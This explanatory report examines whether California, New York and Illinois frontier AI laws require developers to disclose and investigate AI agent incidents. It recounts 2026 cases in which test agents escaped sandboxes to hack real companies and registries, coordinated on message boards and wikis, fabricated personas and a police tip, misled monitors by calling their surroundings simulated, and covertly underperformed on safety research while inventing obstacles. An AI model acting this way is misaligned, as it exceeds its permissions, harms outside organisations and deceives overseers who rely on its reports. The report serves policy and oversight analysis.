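# Must frontier AI developers disclose and independently investigate agent incidents?

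## The laws, the companies and the basic terms

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), three US states have enacted them: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Each law requires developers to report certain safety incidents to state officials, but the duty covers only a short list of grave events, and the reports are not public. None of the three laws requires an independent investigation into why an incident happened.

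In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the law. In August, the company asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

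A serious event of this sort raises two questions: what the company must report and to whom, and who finds out why it happened. State laws cover part of the first question and very little of the second. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force throughout 2026; the other two start on 1 January 2027.

### Models, developers and agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, called weights, that training adjusts. A foundation model is trained on a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The Illinois Senate Democrats gave ChatGPT and Claude as examples when they described whom their state's law covers.

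The laws apply to the largest of these models, called frontier models. The official definition, on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, and a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach that threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification.

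A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore be a frontier developer but not a large one. A firm that only builds products on another company's model is usually neither. The laws also do not require a company to report an incident just because an agent has broken into its systems.

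The 10^26 threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions need updating, but it cannot change them itself. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

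An AI agent is a model-based system that takes actions as well as producing answers. The committee's analysis, following the International AI Safety Report, describes agents as systems that plan towards a goal, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and create files or act on websites with little or no human oversight. The committee's list of uses includes online shopping, software development and cyberattacks.

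Suppose someone tells an agent to order a week's groceries for under $100. The agent searches the shop's website for each item, replaces the out-of-stock bread with another loaf, fills the basket and pays with a stored card, without anyone approving each step. Now suppose the customer's login has expired, so the agent searches the customer's email, finds the password to a relative's account and orders through that instead. The groceries arrive, but nobody gave the agent permission to use the relative's account. An agent incident is an event like this, in which an AI system acting through tools does something unauthorised or harmful, whether in a test, inside the developer's own business or in public use. No state's frontier AI law would require a report of this incident.

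Before release, developers try agents in a test environment, a set of computers that resembles the real world but should have no connection to it. For the grocery agent, this might be a mock shop with invented products and a card that charges nobody. If the testers overlook a working internet connection on one machine, the agent can reach a real shop and may behave there exactly as it would in the mock one.

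Internal use means a developer's use of a model in its own business, for instance to write software or run research, often before customers have access. The statutes use the phrase without defining it, and they do not define an agent or a test environment either, so it is open to argument whether a safety test counts as internal use. This matters less than it might seem, because the central legal concept, catastrophic risk, covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and so can include events before release. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will materially contribute through certain listed kinds of conduct to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

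### Frameworks, reports and investigations

Five things are easy to confuse here: a safety framework, a transparency report, an incident report, public disclosure and an investigation into causes.

A safety framework (the statutes call it a frontier AI framework) is a document that sets out how a company manages catastrophic risk. Each large frontier developer must write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year. It must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, the legal category of events that trigger a report. The company chooses its method, but the states can penalise it for breaking its own framework. A developer does not have to promise an outside inquiry after every serious incident, but if its framework included that promise, on a plain reading the developer would have to keep it.

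This arrangement is weakest on verifying compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objected that California has no systematic way to do this and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper argued against copying the law nationally, but the bill's history supports the objection, since lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill. Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028.

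Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A company can therefore test a model and use it internally for months before it has to publish a transparency report. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them to disclose those assessments publicly.

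An incident report is a notice to a government body about one event. It is separate from the transparency report, and none of the three laws requires a company to amend a transparency report because of something the model did after release.

Public disclosure means telling everyone else. Filing an incident report does not do this, because all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, but it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, pointed out. A company may choose whether to publish its own account, but if it does, the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

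An investigation is an inquiry into causes, such as why the agent had a route out of the test and why nobody noticed sooner. It is independent when the developer does not control the people running it and they can obtain the evidence they need. The statutes require much less. California's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" each report that a developer submits, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, give their own officials the same duty. Those officials review the company's own description of the event. If the company later learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to. The only investigation California's act mentions is a developer's own inquiry into a concern raised by one of its employees.

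New York's act leaves a little more room for new requirements, because the office that administers it may consider further reporting rules, including rules on "post-critical safety incident information". Such a rule could require companies to explain what caused an incident. That would be a significant addition, though the explanation would still come from the company.

### The three laws

California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill from State Senator Scott Wiener that would have created a state board to oversee the largest models. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier AI, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

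*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind this approach. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. AEI likewise defends mandated transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both arguments depend on officials learning enough to verify what companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. For incidents, the arrangements for trusting companies are so far much more developed than those for verifying their claims.

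In California, developers and members of the public submit incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, which is linked from the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that finalized it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It replaced a computing-based definition of a large developer with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.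 The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities. California's law has no such express territorial limit, so it may apply to developers based elsewhere.

Incident reports in New York will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers will pay for the office, which has a general power to make rules under the act. California's statute does not give that power to the Office of Emergency Services.

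Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The Springfield Business Journal reported that he signed it on 6 July, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. Developers there must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and submit to audits.

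MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the definitions in the three laws are nearly identical. A company that qualifies as a frontier developer in one state will therefore almost certainly qualify in the others, provided its models operate there. MultiState also notes that OpenAI has endorsed the laws' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

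| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
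| Who must report incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| State register of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

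New York and Illinois will publish the names on their registers, which should settle which companies count as large. California's law has no equivalent, so outsiders have to work out which companies qualify there from revenue figures and whatever companies disclose about their training runs.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but in all three statutes the penalty for failing to report applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that failed to report such an incident would break the law, but the acts set no fine for it. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a penalty case against a large developer.

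## The agent incidents of 2026 and how they became known

Most of the agent incidents that became public in 2026 began as tests of how well a model could break into computers. Developers run these cybersecurity evaluations before release to learn how much damage a model could do and what safeguards it will need. They usually switch off some of the protections included in customers' versions, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on another machine and tell the model to break in and fetch it. The exercise normally runs in an isolated test environment, or sandbox. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' systems during such tests, usually because the isolation had failed or had never been in place.

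### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a safeguarded version. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it took most of the actions described below. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, agents found a way out of the sandbox and onto the public internet starting on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises and tried to get them.

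Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into some of the live systems that run Hugging Face's service. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took internal credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents in separate test runs shared what they found on an improvised message board, so when one agent found a way in, the others could use it. Hugging Face was the main victim, but OpenAI (2026) added in an update on 28 July that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

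Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real security signals from noise. Staff then fixed the vulnerability and rebuilt the affected machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack and that it did not know which model the system used. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

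On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour by agents inside its own network. On 20 July responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI went public the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that this was eight days after the break-in ended and five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

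OpenAI's accounts leave some doubt about who discovered the break-in. Its post of 21 July said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the chronology in its technical report, however, the alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended and concerned separate activity, which staff did not connect with Hugging Face at the time. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI knew nothing until the attack was over. The dates support that report and indicate that Hugging Face discovered the break-in, while OpenAI identified whose agents were responsible.

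OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July another alert led them to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took that service offline, tightened its restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

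It is unclear how far up the company this knowledge went. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the agents' messages in early July and shut the operation down. OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board at that point, although responders had identified it on 27 June. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

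### The four Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. In each case Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise and told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. The test environment, which belonged to an outside testing company called Irregular, had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

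The most serious of the three involved Claude Opus 4.7. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, extracting credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the fifteen belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded the target was real.

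Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The public heard within a week of the start of the search, but the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed nothing. Anthropic declined to name the companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so outsiders cannot ask them for their side.

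The search had also missed another set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, about eight months later, in a longer assessment of all four cases.

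Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an automated search had already missed one incident, and a model's written reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, they failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

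The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents and its description of the damage. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude took the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it thought it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. According to the September summary, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from its real target. The July post had not mentioned any deletion.

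### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. It had set seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, but nobody had told them what they must not do with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this case separately from the company's own because no sandbox had failed and nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

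AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, and sent harmful files and messages to real people. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

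AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body, later that day, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It published its account on 4 August. The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran, and the agents had been acting on real targets for up to three days.

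### Irregular's other clients: OpenAI, Meta and Google

An OpenAI test at Irregular also went wrong, as Anthropic's had. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of these cases on his weblog, quotes OpenAI's early August post about the test, a capture-the-flag exercise. Irregular had meant to isolate the exercise from the internet but did not. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and OpenAI's model exploited the real website, much as Opus 4.7 had done. The quoted passage does not cover who noticed the incident or when it happened.

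The news site The Information first reported Meta's case, under the headline *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August. According to the statement quoted in Gold's CNN article, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a misconfiguration by Irregular had let Meta's Muse Spark model onto the internet during an evaluation, and the model had exploited a weakness in another company's security. Meta did not name the company, and its statement left open when the break-in happened, who discovered it and what the model took. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described the statement on NPR as very brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue a full retrospective.

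Google took longer to disclose its incidents. In May, Gemini models that Irregular was testing in a capture-the-flag exercise reached the open internet and broke into three companies' systems. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models reportedly took no information. Google says that in each case the model ended the intrusion once it had determined that the company was real. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google's reasons were that the companies had suffered no harm and that the models had stopped on their own. The public so far has only Google's word for these claims, though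 both may be true.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic next disclosed, on 9 October, that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in internal use and in tests other than hacking exercises (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

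The company's post did not name the websites, but The New York Times did in a report that Willison quotes. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told the paper that agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Agents also sent a made-up homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to an excerpt from the same report in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026). The agents were apparently meant to work on practice sites, and Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) attributes the visa applications to those sites failing to load. The White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such behaviour immediately.

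One of the applications dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). So most came after Anthropic had published its July incidents and begun hardening its cybersecurity tests. It evidently did not harden its form-filling tests in time. None of these accounts explains who noticed the applications, or whether the search of 481 million transcripts, which included many evaluations outside cybersecurity, missed them or rated them less severe than the break-ins.

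### What outsiders found

The last group of cases came to light without the developer's help. In a report published around the start of September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen showed that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages for each other on public wikis. The agents seem to have been working on a research task for which they had legitimate access to the web. They discovered that they could edit the wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages to help each other with the task. They made their first test edits on 11 May.

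About a week later Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. The public therefore learned of the attack from people outside the company. On 28 July OpenAI had written that its review so far had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, and that may still be correct.

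These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own sites. In early October it confirmed that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. The edits seem to have started on 12 May, nearly five months earlier. Willison guesses that the same group of agents, or a similar one, was behind the activity on the other wikis.

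### Counting by route of discovery

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April | Anthropic, in old logs | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | Anthropic, in old logs | Anthropic, 9 September |
| Agents in UK government tests | 25–28 July | AISI | AISI, 4 August |
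| OpenAI model at a real website | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI, early August |
| Meta model at an unnamed company | Unclear | Unclear | The Information, August |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Unclear | Wall Street Journal, September |
| Claude's visa forms and police tip | May and August (visa forms) | Unclear | Anthropic, 9 October |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | From May | Outside researchers | The researchers, around the start of September |
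| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | The researchers, September |
| OpenAI agents on Wikimedia sites | From May | Wikimedia | Wikimedia, October |

This makes 13 cases, if each Claude break-in counts separately and Google's three count as one. By route of discovery they divide as follows:

- the developer's own monitoring at the time: none
- the developer's later search of old logs: four
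- the affected organisation: two
- outside researchers: two
- a government tester: one
- unclear: four

The totals depend on some judgement calls. Counting Wikimedia and the other wikis as one case would leave only one discovery by an affected organisation. The list also omits a Medicare breach because it is unclear how that breach came to light. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that after this breach the company added monitoring that lets staff halt training immediately.

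The zero for live monitoring reflects a real weakness at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's monitoring caught agents misbehaving inside its own network on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but did not catch them inside Hugging Face. Anthropic has admitted that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. However, the count would leave out any case in which a developer's monitoring stopped an agent soon after it reached a real system and the developer told nobody. State law would seldom have required the developer to disclose it, and Google's silence until a newspaper called shows that a company can know about such an incident for weeks without publishing it. The count also leaves out every incident that nobody has noticed.

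The count cannot show how common agent incidents are or which developer has had the most. Anthropic has four break-ins on the list largely because it searched its logs and published what it found. A company that never looked would have none on the list. The cases are also not independent. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and the same contractor was involved in incidents at all four developers.

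The count gives a minimum, and the cases in it show that an intrusion can go unnoticed for months. Google did not learn of Gemini's May break-ins until late July. Anthropic did not detect Claude's January break-in for about seven months, and could find it in August only because it still had the transcripts.

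## Which incidents state law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Constantin, it also did not require Anthropic and Meta to report the break-ins they disclosed soon afterwards. This is because developers must report only critical safety incidents, which the law defines in four categories. Three require actual harm, and the other applies only when a model deceives its own developer in a way that points to catastrophic risk.

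### The four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
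- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The weights category covers theft and tampering. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's safeguards. Yet the developer does not have to report a theft under this category until it leads to a death or an injury, which might come months later and be hard to trace to the stolen copy. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody got hurt, this category would not require the company to report it.

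The same act's whistleblower chapter defines the weights category more broadly. It adds property damage to death and injury, and it covers all foundation models, not only frontier ones. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not widen what a company must report, but it shows that the legislature had broader wording available.

Catastrophic harm depends on the threshold described earlier: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute through one of three kinds of conduct:

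- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The wording is ambiguous about when a catastrophic risk materialises. The more natural reading is that it materialises only when the damage passes the threshold, but a lawyer could argue that a cyberattack causing $100 million in damage is harm from a catastrophic risk that has partly materialised.

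The act does not define loss of control, but it requires that someone be injured. One person's broken wrist would be enough, while property damage does not meet the requirement. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, the damage would be too small to count as catastrophic harm, and the event would not count as loss of control either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, described the law as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", which is broader than the statute.

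Deception is the only category that does not require anyone to have been harmed. It does have several other conditions, and the last, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is vague. The act does not define how large an increase must be to count as material, and the developer makes that judgement first because it decides whether to file a report.

The three states' definitions are so similar that an event outside California's list will almost always fall outside New York's and Illinois's too. The states differ more on deadlines and on who receives the reports.

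### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

The weights category does not cover this incident, because OpenAI's agents took credentials, data and code, but not a frontier model's weights. Even if they had copied such weights from Hugging Face's servers, the category would not apply, because nobody died or was physically injured.

The incident meets every part of the definition of catastrophic harm except scale. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. But Hugging Face recovered by fixing a vulnerability and rebuilding the affected machines, which almost certainly cost far less than $1 billion.

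OpenAI fairly clearly lost control of its models. The agents left the sandbox, reached the internet again after OpenAI had tightened its restrictions, and spent three days inside another company's systems. But they injured nobody, so the statute's loss-of-control category does not apply.

It is less clear whether the agents used deception. They subverted a control when they broke out of the sandbox, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a deceptive technique, and neither is leaving messages for other agents on an improvised board. The better argument for deception is that the agents were trying to get the solutions to their own exercises, and using them would have given OpenAI a false picture of what its models could do. OpenAI could reply that a test score is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. A critic might answer that developers use these scores to decide which safeguards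 a model needs.

The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit security weaknesses in its assigned targets, and OpenAI did not design the test to find out whether models would deceive their developer. When agents cooperate to break into a real company's servers, that is at least some evidence that catastrophic risk has increased. A determined regulator could therefore have argued that the breach qualified, but it would have had to establish every condition, and deception would have been the hardest.

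California officials treated the breach as below the reporting threshold. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, responded that Governor Newsom should have gone with the original draft, meaning SB 1047.

The governor's later order also implies that the law did not cover these events. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom told a state agency to recommend ways of updating the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported.

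### Break-ins that hurt nobody

Most of the other 2026 cases are easier to classify. An agent that enters a company's systems and copies files will not trigger a report unless it also deceives its developer, no matter how important the files are or how long the agent stays. Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems and, as far as anyone has reported, took nothing. Even if they had taken every customer record, SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

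Some agents deceived outsiders, but the act's deception category covers only deception "against the frontier developer". During the British government's tests, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. In another case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

The Mythos 5 case raises a different problem. The model's statements that its surroundings were simulated misled Anthropic's new monitors, but if the model believed those statements, or had convinced itself of them, it was not using a deceptive technique to subvert the monitors. The statute's wording implies some kind of purpose, which a developer has to infer from text the model wrote. Anthropic's view of how far to trust such text changed between July and September.

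Even an injury would not always settle whether an incident must be reported. A test agent might attack a real hospital instead of the fictional one in its exercise, and a patient might be hurt when a machine stopped working. The developer could still say that it never lost control, because the model did what it was told to do and the mistake was in the network settings. Anthropic first explained its July incidents in roughly this way. A definition of loss of control would make this argument harder to make.

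### GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance

A finding that OpenAI published on 4 November 2026 is a harder case because it involves no break-in. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI compared its performance on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was framed as safety research, a drop of more than a third. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

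OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it did find an association with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many tasks of this sort.

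Nobody was hurt and no model weights went missing, so only the deception category could apply. The model deceived its developer by inventing an obstacle to explain unfinished work, so this incident fits the category more closely than the Hugging Face breach does. The evaluation exception would cover at most part of the evidence, because OpenAI's staff had already seen the behaviour in their ordinary work before OpenAI built the matched tasks to measure it.

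It is harder to show that the model was subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". A safety research project is not yet a control, although spoiling it could weaken controls developed later. The monitors' failure to notice does not prove that the model was trying to evade them. The argument would be much stronger if the model hid its poor work specifically to evade the monitors.

It is unclear whether the incident met the final condition, materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers expect to use models for more of their safety research, and a model that does this work badly without anyone noticing could make its successors less safe. But the measured gap was six percentage points on a set of coding tasks, and the model's reluctance seems to have been tied partly to work that many people would find objectionable. A developer could reasonably decide to report the incident or not to.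 Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it.

### The wider definitions that lawmakers dropped

SB 1047 would have applied to models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Developers would have had to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

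- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested
- theft, escape or unauthorised access involving the model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm

Critical harm meant events such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike under SB 53, an incident qualified if it made such harm more likely, even if the harm did not happen.

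New York's original RAISE text, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used a very similar list. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to report an incident on the list if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with a definition close to California's before any developer had to report under the original text.

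Both would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked its agents to solve exercises, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so they were acting autonomously beyond the request. The sandbox's failure was also a serious failure of technical controls. New York's wording fits the link to critical harm better. SB 1047 required the incident itself to make such harm more likely, and a company could argue that a break-in at a software host did not make mass casualties more likely. It would be harder to deny that the break-in was evidence of a raised risk, which is New York's test, because it showed agents finding vulnerabilities, sharing them and using them against a live target.

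This partly supports Wiener's complaint, but only on reporting. Other parts of SB 1047 would have done less about tests. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would have banned using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation, where most of the 2026 incidents began. The bill would also have required an outside audit every year from 2026, and an auditor might have noticed that test environments were poorly isolated.

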